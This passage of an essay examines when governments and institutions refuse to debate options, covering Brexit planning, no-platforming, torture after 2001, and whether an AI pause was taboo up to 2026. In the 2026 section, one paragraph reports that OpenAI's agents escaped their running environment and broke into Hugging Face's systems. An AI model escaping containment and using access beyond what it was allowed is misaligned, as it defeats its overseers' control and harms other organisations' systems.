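Oliver Letwin, the minister in charge of the preparations after the vote, offered a different defence in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *Implications of Leaving the EU for UK's role in the World* (2016). Cameron had resigned, and Letwin said nobody could impose a negotiating strategy on the next prime minister. This was true, but Cameron had said before the vote that he would stay whatever the result. Two days later Simon McDonald, the most senior official at the Foreign Office, told the committee that officials do prepare for a general election, but that the referendum was different because they had known the government would remain in place. If so, they had more reason to expect that ministers would use a plan.

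Letwin's own list of tasks also weakens his defence. He was assembling a team, looking for trade negotiators, and working out which tariffs and other barriers each industry might face without a trade agreement. His staff were writing papers that set out options without recommending any. Any prime minister would have needed this work, and officials could have started it before the vote.

Hammond's stronger point was that the uncertainty came from having to negotiate with 27 other governments. A British plan couldn't have settled what they would accept. A few months' head start might have saved time and given ministers a better idea of their choices, but it wouldn't have resolved the disagreements over what kind of exit Britain wanted.

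The danger of a leak is hard to judge. Blunt pointed out that preparations for a change of government at a general election never leak. Newton mentions no leak from the F.U. group in almost three years. In 2016 the Treasury and the Bank said openly that they were preparing for market trouble, and Letwin thought their plan had worked very well. But tariff studies would have involved many more people than the F.U. group did, some with strong views on the referendum.

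### Comparing the two bans

If a Leave vote had one chance in three and a plan had one chance in ten of leaking, the ban would have been worthwhile only if a leak did more than three times as much harm as being unprepared. The government could have believed this, since a misleading headline in the last week might have swung a close vote before anyone could correct it.

But an accurate leak about a coming devaluation lets traders profit at the public's expense, while one about what officials expect from leaving the European Union may simply leave voters better informed. The government was also openly campaigning for one side, so a leaked study would probably not have been a much greater intervention than the warnings its ministers were already giving.

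Wilson's government had a stronger reason for silence than Cameron's, since a leak could have brought on the devaluation before anyone was ready. Yet Wilson's officials prepared in secret, and they had a timetable and a set of measures ready when the government devalued. Cameron's government allowed planning only for the first shock to the markets, even though voters might choose the option on a known date.

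Bernard Jenkin, who chaired another committee of MPs, wanted the civil service to be free to make any preparations it thought necessary, whatever ministers said. McDonald replied to Blunt that officials work for the government of the day. A government that can't trust its staff to keep a secret may prefer McDonald's rule, but it then needs another way to make sure somebody prepares for the result it doesn't want.

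The Foreign Affairs Committee soon worried that the government was repeating the mistake. In March 2017 it found no evidence of serious planning for leaving without an agreement, even though ministers were threatening to walk away from a bad one, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Foreign Affairs Committee article 50 dereliction of duty to fail to plan* (2017). This time, being unprepared also gave the other governments less reason to believe the threat.

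## When is it right to refuse to debate an option?

Ministers who forbid officials to discuss an option usually fear a leak. Universities, newspapers and conference hosts worry instead that inviting someone to argue for a bad idea makes it look better than it is. The philosopher Neil Levy develops this argument in *Why No-Platforming is Sometimes a Justifiable Position* (2019). No-platforming means keeping someone out of a public debate because others consider their beliefs dangerous or unacceptable.

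### What an invitation tells the audience

Levy distinguishes evidence for or against a claim from higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how credible a claim or speaker is. Suppose two friends split a restaurant bill, and one works out that each owes £34 while the other gets £36. If they are equally good at arithmetic, both should become less confident in their answers, although neither has learned anything new about the prices.

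An invitation gives the audience similar evidence. When a prestigious host chooses a speaker, listeners reasonably infer that she is worth hearing. They have no such reason to listen to a soapbox speaker at Hyde Park Corner, who chose himself. If a university hosts a climate change sceptic and invites a scientist to refute her claims a week later, the scientist's arguments about the climate won't change the fact that the university treated the sceptic as worth hearing. Levy concludes that when a host has good reason to think a position is wrong, inviting someone to defend it creates misleading evidence that argument can't remove.

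The effect may still be small beside a good rebuttal. Suppose an audience gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true, and believes the university is three times as likely to invite someone to defend a true claim as a false one. News of the invitation raises its estimate to 25 per cent. If the audience then hears evidence that is ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, its estimate drops to about 3 per cent. Without the invitation it would have dropped to about 1 per cent, but 3 per cent is still well below the original 10. Levy should worry about people who hear of the invitation but miss the rebuttal, because they stay at 25 per cent.

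People also draw conclusions from a refusal. When a reader pointed out that excluded speakers present themselves as dissident truth-tellers, Levy agreed that this was a real risk, but replied that creationists have sought debates with famous scientists just so they could say they had taken part. He said it was partly an empirical question which risk is bigger. The answer presumably depends on how much the audience trusts the host. People who trust a university will take its refusal as a sign that the claim is worthless, while people who think it hides inconvenient truths may conclude the opposite.

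Levy's argument fits false claims better than policy options. If a university invites someone to say that an option deserves study, the audience learns that the university thinks so too, and the university may be right even if the option turns out to be bad. Levy says the appropriate response to misplaced credibility is often to attack the speaker's credentials or motives, for example by revealing that an oil company pays the speaker. But in Loury's model, fear of such attacks keeps careful people quiet, and listeners can't always tell a deserved attack from a routine one.

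### Refusing incompetent speakers

In *No Platforming*, Simpson and Srinivasan (2018) defend some refusals on narrower grounds. They doubt that indirect harm can justify a university excluding speakers. If activists can blame a feminist's views about gender for violence against trans women, they can also blame an economist who opposes generous welfare for the hardships of the poor, and each side will end up trying to exclude the other.

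Simpson and Srinivasan start instead from the fact that universities choose between views all the time, as when journal editors reject papers or lecturers leave cranks off the syllabus. Following the legal scholar Robert Post, they say that academic freedom protects experts' power to make such decisions without interference from donors, managers or governments. A university may therefore turn away a Holocaust denier, or an oil company lobbyist who spreads misinformation about the climate, because they flout the standards of history or climate science. But students who block the economist violate academic freedom if her colleagues consider her competent, even if many of them think she is wrong.

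Excluding speakers for bad methods, while admitting careful advocates of unpopular policies, should reduce the share of careless speakers on campus, which is the opposite of what the backfire argument predicts.

In practice, experts may disagree about who is competent. Simpson and Srinivasan call the campaign against a lecture by the feminist writer Germaine Greer a hard case, because scholars in the relevant fields dispute whether her views on trans women are still open to inquiry. They also suggest that students can sometimes correct their professors' prejudices about which views deserve attention, which would make it harder to tell a judgement of competence from a political campaign. Their argument covers only universities, but most policy questions are settled in parliaments and newspapers. Simpson and Srinivasan accept that even cranks may speak in the public square.

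### Keeping a closed mind

The philosopher Jeremy Fantl asks how an individual should respond to an argument she can't refute. By open-mindedness he means a willingness to become less confident if, after spending time with an argument, she finds every step compelling and can't find a flaw. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2024) summarises his case for sometimes refusing to be open-minded in this sense. Fantl argues that people can know something despite an argument they can't answer, as they do when they read Zeno's proofs that nothing moves. If they know that an argument's conclusion is false, they know that the argument is misleading and shouldn't let it change their minds. He applies this to controversial subjects too, including vaccines and global warming.

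He admits that his book offers little advice on how to tell whether you know something. Someone who is certain without knowing will follow the same rule just as confidently. The experts who, by Macedo and Lee's account, treated doubts about lockdowns as a moral failing presumably thought they knew. Whether to adopt a policy also depends on forecasts and on how people value the results, and few advocates could claim to know both.

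People can discuss an option without being open to changing their minds about it. Fantl accepts that they may do so for other reasons, such as to persuade an audience, but he thinks it is hard to do this well without hiding how closed-minded they are. McCormick (2024), in *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, is more hopeful. She imagines a good friend who loses a job, spends months online and begins to repeat QAnon conspiracy theories. She could listen and try to understand what attracted the friend to these ideas without suggesting that they might be true. An editor could likewise publish a debate about an option he is sure is wrong, and readers would hear the objections to it.

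### Thinking about the unthinkable

Some people refuse to debate an option because they think it is wrong even to consider it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a value sacred when people say they would never trade it for something like money. A taboo trade-off sets a sacred value against an ordinary one, while a tragic trade-off sets two sacred values against each other. In the hospital experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, the director who agonised over choosing between money and a child's life faced a taboo trade-off, and his hesitation outraged readers. The researchers also found that people try to reaffirm their own values after contact with a taboo trade-off, a response they call moral cleansing.

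The people who were outraged have a reasonable defence. A father who spends an afternoon deciding whether to sell his daughter has shown that he is a bad father, even if he decides against it. But a hospital director with a fixed budget has to weigh lives against money, whether he admits it or not. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often accept such a trade-off once it is described as routine or tragic. Officials who face a taboo may therefore keep making the trade-off and describe it differently.

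### Torture after 2001

American law already made torture a crime when al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001. Within weeks, the Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz was arguing in public that the government should plan for exceptions, an idea he developed in his 2002 book *Why Terrorism Works*. He believed that if interrogators were holding a terrorist who knew where a bomb was about to explode, they would torture him whatever the law said. Dershowitz said that he opposed torture, but that if it was going to happen, a judge should have to issue a warrant first. An official would then have to present evidence and take responsibility by name, whereas superiors can deny all knowledge of what interrogators do in secret. He expected this to reduce torture.

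The judge Richard Posner thought torture might be justified in an extreme emergency, but he opposed writing rules for it because officials would test how far the rules could stretch. Israel's experience somewhat supports his worry. In 1987, an official Israeli commission approved "moderate" physical pressure on terrorism suspects, and human rights groups then reported that interrogators used it routinely. The Supreme Court ruled in 1999 that interrogators had no authority to do so. But the detailed guidelines were secret and interrogators didn't need a judge's warrant, so this wasn't a test of Dershowitz's scheme.

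The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a broader objection in his 2005 article *Torture and Positive Law*. He called the ban on torture an archetype, a rule that stands for a wider principle, in this case that the law does not rule by brutality. Lawyers rely on the ban when they argue against lesser cruelties. If torture became legal in some cases, an official who had beaten a prisoner could say he had done something milder than the law sometimes allows. Waldron was dismayed that well-known American jurists were defending torture. But he discussed the ban at length himself, so he objected more to treating it as negotiable than to discussing it.

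The philosopher Slavoj Žižek went further. He could imagine torturing someone in a desperate situation, but thought he should then regard the act as inexcusable and never turn it into a principle. He considered commentators who only called for an open debate about torture more dangerous than those who recommended it, because they made torture respectable while keeping a clear conscience. He saw it as a sign of progress that nobody has to argue against rape. Like Levy, he thought the debate itself would influence people, whatever the debaters concluded.

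The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) didn't wait for the outcome. In August 2002, a secret Justice Department memo advised that physical pain counted as torture only if it was as severe as the pain of organ failure or death. That month the CIA waterboarded the prisoner Abu Zubaydah at least 83 times. The government called its methods "enhanced interrogation", which Moller's *Dilemmas of Political Correctness* describes as an Orwellian euphemism. In 2005 President George W. Bush said, "We do not torture." Officials respected the taboo on the word while approving methods that most people would call torture, much as Tetlock's findings would suggest.

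The Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its investigation in 2014. It counted 119 prisoners, at least 39 of whom went through the harsh methods. Two psychologists who had never conducted a real interrogation designed those methods, and the CIA repeatedly misled the White House and Congress about them. The committee also concluded that the methods were not an effective way to get intelligence, although the CIA and the committee's Republican members disputed this.

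This record supports Dershowitz's argument, because the people who ran the programme in secret did badly on all four marks of care, and a judge might have stopped some of what they did. But the taboo hadn't silenced careful advocates, since Dershowitz was on television and in the newspapers. The FBI withdrew its agents from Abu Zubaydah's interrogation because of the methods, not for fear of discussing them, though this left him to harsher questioners. The CIA had also asked for legal approval and got it from compliant lawyers. Judges who met in secret and heard only the government's side might have been nearly as compliant.

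The taboo also seems to have made the programme easier to end. When the 2002 memo leaked in June 2004, the Justice Department withdrew it within weeks, though it later wrote new memos that allowed much the same methods. Congress banned cruel treatment of prisoners in 2005, President Barack Obama stopped the programme in 2009, and in 2015 Congress restricted interrogators to the methods in the Army's published manual. Donald Trump promised during his 2016 campaign to bring back waterboarding and worse, but once in office he deferred to his defence secretary, who opposed it. Supporters of the programme had always had to deny that it was torture, so exposing the details embarrassed them more than it would have if judges had been signing torture warrants for years.

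Opinion polls give some support to Žižek's fear that debate would normalise torture. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that torturing suspected terrorists was often or sometimes justified rose from 43 per cent in 2004 to 53 per cent in 2011. But respectable debate was only one possible cause of the rise. By then the public had also learned that its government had used these methods, and many Republicans were defending a president they had voted for.

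### Silence as an ordinary vice

Festenstein (2018), in *Self-Censorship for Democrats*, thinks people should sometimes tolerate self-censorship, even though keeping quiet out of fear sounds like a failure of democracy. He uses the term only where someone withholds a view we would expect her to express, and does so because others have power or influence over her. Ordinary tact doesn't count. Borrowing a phrase from the political theorist Judith Shklar, he calls self-censorship an "ordinary vice" of democratic societies.

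Festenstein's main example is a racist who keeps his opinions to himself because he fears for his job and social life. The motive isn't admirable, but the people he would have insulted find it easier to take part in public debate. Festenstein considers this self-censorship tolerable where nothing else would protect them. He wants people to judge each case separately, and he acknowledges that a racist who can't speak plainly may turn to coded language.

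In this example, fear silences a careless speaker, so the quality of debate probably improves. The argument is weaker for policy proposals that insult nobody. If a civil servant hides her doubts about a tax, her silence doesn't make it easier for anyone else to speak, and her colleagues don't learn what she knows.

Moller accepts that norms against insulting mistreated groups have done much good, but he worries that they can also harm the people they are meant to protect, because they filter out useful information. He quotes a report that some American law teachers had stopped teaching rape law to avoid complaints from distressed students. Graduates would then know less about laws that could protect women.

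Another of Moller's examples is the 2013 crash of an Asiana Airlines flight at San Francisco. Commentators ridiculed the suggestion that Korean deference to senior colleagues had contributed to it. The official investigation later found that the pilot's deference to authority had probably played some role in his failure to abandon the landing. The investigators could still say so, which shows that the norm had only made the explanation harder to offer. Moller doesn't want to abolish these norms, and he admits that it is hard to add up their harms and benefits.

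He also adds a detail to the case of Philipp Jenninger, who had to resign over his speech about Nazi Germany. A Jewish leader later gave the same speech in a synagogue and, as he had predicted, nobody objected. So a few people can say what others can't, but a debate that relies on them will miss whatever they don't know.

### What makes a refusal easier to defend

A refusal is easiest to defend when the discussion itself does the damage. Talk of devaluation in the 1960s made traders sell pounds, and no later argument could bring back the reserves the Bank of England had spent. A racist insult also does harm when someone says it. Most policy options do harm only if a government adopts them, which leaves time to argue first. Torture is somewhere in between, if Waldron is right that treating the ban as negotiable weakens other protections. Some scientists similarly feared that talk of solar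 geoengineering as a cheap remedy would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

It also matters whether people will want the option anyway. Refusing to study surrender did the United States little harm after 1958, because it never came close to surrendering. But terrorists will attack again, the planet is still warming, and the date of the British referendum was fixed. In such cases, a refusal mainly affects who is prepared when people want the option. Still, the mixed evidence on excluding radical parties suggests that demand alone doesn't show a refusal will backfire.

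A third consideration is how much anyone could still learn from the debate. *Not Up for Debate*, an article about universities, calls an issue epistemically settled when evidence and cogent arguments support only one side. A biologist, for example, is unlikely to discover anything by debating a creationist. But the article finds reasons against no-platforming even on settled issues, and reasons for it on unsettled ones, though stronger reasons can override any of them. One familiar reason for debating a settled issue comes from John Stuart Mill, who thought that people forget why a belief is true if they never hear it challenged. On an unsettled issue, a prestigious invitation could give one side an advantage that its evidence doesn't justify. Policy options are rarely settled as a whole, because people who agree on the facts may still disagree about which trade-offs are worth making.

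The last consideration is whether careful people can go on studying the option somewhere. Here is how the four apply to some of the refusals discussed so far:

| Refusal | Does discussion itself do harm? | Will demand persist? | Is the issue settled? | Can careful study continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation, 1964–67 | Yes, it causes selling | Probably, while the pound is weak | No | Yes, in secret |
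| Planning for a Leave vote, 2016 | Perhaps, if a leak sways voters | Yes, until the vote | No | Only outside most departments |
| Outdoor geoengineering experiments | Perhaps, if it weakens emission cuts | Probably, as warming continues | No | Partly, with computer models and some field trials |
| Torture warrants after 2001 | Perhaps, if it weakens the ban | Yes, after attacks | The law is, the ethics of emergencies less so | Yes, in universities |

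Wilson's ban on discussing devaluation is the easiest of these to defend, at least at first, because talking about it did immediate harm and a small group of officials kept a plan ready. Cameron's ban on planning is the hardest to defend, because it was doubtful that planning would sway voters, and most departments did no planning.

When public discussion of an option is harmful but demand for it will persist, a government can move the work into a closed forum. But secrecy didn't make the CIA's programme careful. The officials who planned for devaluation passed a dissenting adviser's views on to ministers, while the CIA misled the people who were supposed to check its work. A closed forum is a reasonable substitute for public debate only if its members include people who are free to say the plan is bad, and someone outside can eventually read what they said.

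## Were an AI pause and limits on computing power treated as beyond debate?

An AI pause is a temporary halt to developing AI systems above some level of capability or scale. A compute limit is a legal ceiling on the number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a system. Pause proposals usually use such a limit to define which systems they cover. Developers know roughly how much computing they will use before they train a system, but nobody knows exactly how capable it will be until it exists. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy for how powerful the resulting system will be.

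A company running 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Work on that scale takes a data centre full of specialised chips, so supporters of a limit think governments could enforce it by tracking the chips. But the limit would have to fall over time. If the computation needed to build a given system halved every year, after three years a run just under the original limit would produce a system that had once required eight times as much computation.

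Some computing thresholds trigger requirements for developers rather than limit how much computing power they can use. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The rules would cover only companies with large AI revenues or research budgets. Those companies could train models of any size, provided they tested them, published the results and let independent evaluators review them.

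### Grace's "quasi-taboo"

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), AI risk researcher Katja Grace wrote that the people around her who feared AI would kill everyone had mostly "dismissed and ignored" the idea of slowing it down. In her caricature of their conversations, one group spends 15 years trying to design a superhuman AI of perfect goodness, then gives up because it's too hard. When others suggest stopping the dangerous kind of AI, the group replies that coordinating so many people would be delusional. Grace thought people should judge both projects by the same standard of ambition.

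She had spent months collecting reasons for not trying to slow AI, and most were ordinary arguments. The United States might lose a race to a worse country. Regulators wouldn't understand the technology. Safety research might work best just before dangerous systems arrived, so an early delay would achieve little.

Other reasons had more to do with how advocates would look or feel. Some safety researchers were friends with the people building AI, and campaigning against their work seemed like a betrayal. Some technology enthusiasts hated being on the same side as the Luddites. The phrase "slow down AI" also made people think of sabotage or terrorism, so they dropped the subject before considering more ordinary methods, such as agreements between companies on when to stop. Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo", but added that the taboo still needed explaining.

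The people most likely to want a pause seem to have been the ones avoiding the subject. Grace warned that she saw only a small part of a large community. She also noted that people were already discussing some forms of slowing down, such as shifting research from risky projects to safer ones, under other names. People she argued with in person seemed to move toward her view, which suggests that many of them had never thought the idea through and would listen to someone who had.

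Grace also argued against the feeling that restraint was radical. She pointed out that societies had already held back human cloning, some genetic engineering and geoengineering, usually without a world government forcing them to.

### The 2023 letter and Yudkowsky's airstrike

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. Two days after the letter appeared, the institute claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed it.

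Signing the open letter doesn't seem to have disgraced anyone. The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio had advised on the text, and Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded, publicised his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Some signatories hedged. Other people listed said they had never signed, because malicious users had added false names, as also happened with the Great Barrington Declaration.

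The objections that the Future of Life Institute answered that week were about the proposal. Critics said the letter exaggerated what AI could do and distracted from harms such as discrimination, and that a pause would let other countries catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, and that nobody would win by building a system they couldn't control. The institute chose which objections to answer, so it may have left out cruder ones.

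Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had warned about AI for two decades, thought the letter asked for far too little. In an article for Time, he called for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with a ceiling on computing power that would fall over the years. He wrote that governments should agree to this by treaty and be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the treaty broke the ban. Vice covered the article under the headline *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI*, and its story described him as threatening to "nuke" countries that carried on. Yudkowsky had written that countries should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange, but the attack he described was an airstrike on a data centre.

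Both requests came up at a White House briefing on 30 March, according to a transcript kept by The American Presidency Project. Peter Doocy of Fox News asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, referred to a blueprint from the previous October and a process that was under way. Doocy then quoted Yudkowsky's warning that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked if she agreed that this didn't sound good. She and others in the room laughed. She remarked on his delivery, and when he asked whether the warning was as crazy as it sounded, she said, "We understand what their concerns are."

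Jean-Pierre's replies make it hard to call the pause itself taboo, since she answered the question about the letter politely, if evasively, and only the talk of extinction got a laugh. Some of the laughter was at Doocy's deadpan phrasing. Still, anyone hoping to advise the government would have learned that predicting human extinction sounded slightly ridiculous. Press coverage also blurred the difference between the two requests. *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks* (Asher, 2023) described her as responding to a letter from Yudkowsky's institute, but the letter came from the other institute and Yudkowsky thought it too weak.

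### Nobody to defend six months

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to work out how to do the most good, held a debate on pausing AI among participants who all thought AI was dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* that the organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause, even though many participants had signed the letter that asked for one. The letter was a compromise between other positions, and they had signed it to show support for those.

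The participants gave practical reasons for rejecting the six-month pause. Companies might need that long to prepare for their next big training run anyway. A short pause could also create what the participants called a compute overhang. Suppose developers would have doubled the computation in their largest model by spring and doubled it again by autumn. If a pause prevents the first doubling while chips keep improving, developers may quadruple the computation in one step when the pause ends. Many participants thought small steps were safer because researchers could find and correct problems along the way.

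They proposed several alternatives. Some wanted a "surgical" pause just before AI became dangerous. If the careful developers had a two-year lead by then, they could spend nearly all of it on safety research and still be first. David Manheim preferred to pause until governments had set up a regulator like the one that approves medicines. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop, perhaps for decades.

Nora Belrose opposed any pause. She expected that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to countries that hadn't joined, or work for illegal laboratories that cared less about safety than legal ones. The backfire argument describes the same kind of selection effect, but Belrose attributed it to a ban on developing AI, not to a taboo on discussing such a ban. She also quoted Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes as a sign that a pause could tempt governments into war, using his version of the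 policy as an argument against milder ones.

This debate shows little sign of a taboo. Careful people discussed the costs and safeguards of a pause in detail, most of them under their own names. Manheim thought that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values, and that many opponents were arguing against something other than what supporters wanted. Alexander complained that most participants just posted their manifestos and went home. But the debate took place on a forum for people who already took the danger seriously, so it doesn't show what would have happened to someone who raised the idea in a ministry or at an AI company. One contributor, a researcher at a major AI company, wrote anonymously, which may mean that raising it there carried some risk.

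### Supporters who kept quiet

Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, had signed the letter. In a later post on the same forum, he and his co-author Gabe reported that many people in AI safety had told them privately that a stop would be best but was infeasible. These people campaigned for smaller measures instead and kept quiet about the stop because they feared that asking for something so extreme would make politicians and companies take them less seriously on everything else.

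That last step is the kind of self-censorship Morris modelled, where an adviser changes what she says to protect her influence over later decisions. Believing that a stop is infeasible is different. An advocate who drops an option because it can't pass is choosing where to put her effort, and she may willingly say so if asked.

Leahy and Gabe called the silence lying. They thought it also did practical harm, because politicians who heard respected safety experts praise modest measures concluded that few experts wanted a stop. The measure they meant was the "responsible scaling policy", a company's promise to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used these policies to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They replied "YOU ARE the Overton window" to people who felt trapped by the limits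 of acceptable opinion.

Several readers disagreed. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as she doesn't deny wanting $20. An animal campaigner thought other social movements would have achieved nothing by refusing to compromise. Modest requests can also be sound strategy because they are harder to caricature. If an advocate says she wants a pause but would accept reporting rules, her opponents can quote only the part about the pause.

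Another reader asked whether most of the people Leahy and Gabe had in mind believed that AI progress should stop. If they didn't, they were silent because they disagreed. The post is evidence that some people hid their views, but not of how many did, because it gives no names or numbers for its private conversations and its writers were themselves campaigning for a stop. A survey that asked safety researchers the same questions twice, first anonymously and then under their names, would give a better idea of the number.

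One public case was a hearing in May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A senator asked him about the remark but steered the question toward jobs, and Altman answered about jobs. Another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, objected that Altman hadn't said what his worst fear was. Altman then spoke of causing "significant harm to the world". A reader of Leahy and Gabe's post thought this answer fell well short of what Altman believed.

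Holly Elmore, who began organising protests for PauseAI US in 2023, heard a similar mix of reasons. In *Overton window shift amnesia*, she recalls that safety experts in Berkeley told her a pause was all but impossible, technically and politically. They also thought that the risk of extinction was too "weird" to build a mass movement on, and that politicians would hesitate to take risks over it. If the experts were wrong about how other people would react, their caution helped sustain the taboo, much as tolerant psychology professors may keep quiet because they overestimate how intolerant their colleagues are.

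### 2026: executives start to agree

By 2026 more established figures were discussing a pause in public. In February *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, an article by Lord Hunt, a minister under three Labour prime ministers, urged Britain to lead negotiations for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that would exceed human ability in most intellectual tasks. Hunt compared the moratorium to the treaties on chemical weapons and landmines, and admitted that it was a bad time for international agreements. His article also reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at the World Economic Forum in January that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries would join.

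Anthropic was more cautious in its June proposal. It wanted governments to have the power to block the release of a dangerous model, and said that requiring companies to be open about their safety practices was no longer enough. But blocking a release would not stop a company from training the model. The same month, Elmore claimed that a "partial pause" had occurred when the White House used export controls to cut off access to one of Anthropic's models. That, too, restricted who could use an existing model. She noted, more convincingly, that Mitt Romney, a former Republican candidate for president, had called the risk of extinction from AI the country's most urgent priority.

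That summer, OpenAI's agents escaped from the environment it was running them in and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused parts of its work on advanced models in response, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In early September its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved the problem of controlling AI well enough to keep going at full speed for much longer. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced he was leaving because his company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who led a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10 per cent within a decade.

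OpenAI then declared that it would help to work out when AI development should "slow or stop". A few days later Amodei published a plan for a coordinated slowdown. He asked companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and wanted the government to coordinate the leading companies and then negotiate with other countries, including authoritarian ones. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected the replies of his rivals and partners:

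| Executive | View of a coordinated slowdown | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | In favour | Progress should be slower than it could be, but shouldn't stop |
| Elon Musk, xAI | In favour | Competitors should also test one another's models |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | In favour | The details still need work |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Partly in favour | A handful of companies shouldn't control it |
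| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Against | Each company already has reason to make its own models safe |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Against | Market forces make new laws unnecessary |

The two opponents gave reasons that others could dispute, and neither suggested that Amodei had disgraced himself by raising the subject. Some other critics questioned the motives behind the calls for restraint. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to achieve the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken proposals for mandatory outside audits.

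On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone the main training of its next flagship model from November to January. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), he said the delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company's safeguards weren't ready by then. Smaller research projects would continue. A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. The signatories of the 2023 letter had asked every company to stop for about four times as long, but a leading company had now voluntarily done a small part of that.

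### "The Chinese won't pause"

The Trump administration rejected a slowdown. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep* quoted President Trump's usual comment, "Whoever wins AI, wins". In September his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead in AI.

Bessent gave a reason for rejecting a pause, and people can examine it. It relies on a forecast about China, which a government could test by offering an agreement and seeing what China would accept, and on a judgement about which outcome is worse. Suppose an American pause would cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent, but raise the chance of China taking the lead from 20 to 50 per cent. The pause would then be worthwhile only if the catastrophe were more than seven and a half times as bad as Chinese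 leadership. Someone who shares Hubinger's fear of extinction would probably think it was, but a pause has little to offer anyone who already puts the chance of a catastrophe near zero.

The argument is strongest against a pause by the United States alone. It doesn't apply to Hassabis's position, since he wanted a pause only if other countries joined, and Amodei's plan included negotiations with China. The more relevant objection to a joint pause is a practical one, that nobody could negotiate or enforce it. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quoted one expert who thought it might be harder than the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties. Supporters can try to answer this objection with proposals for inspecting data centres and tracking chips.

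An objection like Bessent's could turn into a taboo if officials started calling people who support a pause disloyal. In the quoted remarks, he attacks only the policy. China came closer to attacking the speakers. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, China dismissed the American executives' proposals as a "Cold War tactic". If each country treats the other's interest in a pause as a trick, diplomats on both sides will have good reason not to suggest one first.

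### What the public wanted

Opinion polls offer some evidence of unmet demand, though less than campaigners claim. Elmore recalls that a pause polled very well after the 2023 letter, and that the experts in Berkeley replied that voters didn't care much about the issue. Their reply was reasonable, because people often tell pollsters they support something that would never affect their vote. Elmore says that by June 2026, Americans ranked the danger of AI above abortion and guns.

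Later that year, a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by NDTV found that 73 per cent of Americans thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society, and 84 per cent of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Majorities in both parties wanted stricter regulation. None of these questions was about a pause. A worker who fears losing her job to AI may want retraining, a tax on the companies or a ban on particular uses. A temporary halt to training larger models wouldn't remove the models her employer has already bought.

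The results therefore can't show whether support for a pause held steady while the mainstream avoided the idea. For that, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about a pause each year since 2023, with an option for people who hadn't thought about it.

### How far the taboo went, and what ended it

An AI pause was at most a partial taboo. Among people who worried about extinction, it seems to have been an awkward subject until about the end of 2022, partly because they had friends in AI and hopes for it. After the 2023 letter, professors and executives could support a pause and expect people to debate it. People who wanted influence over companies and governments still had a reason to hide their support, and some apparently did. Accounts of their silence describe a fear of not being taken seriously, but don't mention anyone who lost a job or an invitation for supporting a pause.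 People ridiculed the talk of human extinction that often accompanied the proposal more than the proposal itself.

There is even less sign that compute limits were taboo. Critics objected to how a limit would work, saying that better training methods would make it obsolete or that companies would find loopholes. Anthropic could put a computing threshold in its own policy proposal without embarrassment, although a threshold that triggers safety tests is much less demanding than a ceiling.

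Argument probably did the most to end the early silence. Grace changed minds in conversation before she published her essay, and the 2023 letter then showed hesitant people how many others were concerned. In the post that complained about tactical silence, Leahy and Gabe also wrote that people could now discuss the risk of extinction and "not be a weirdo". The Hugging Face breach came nearly three years later, after Hassabis, Hunt and Romney had spoken.

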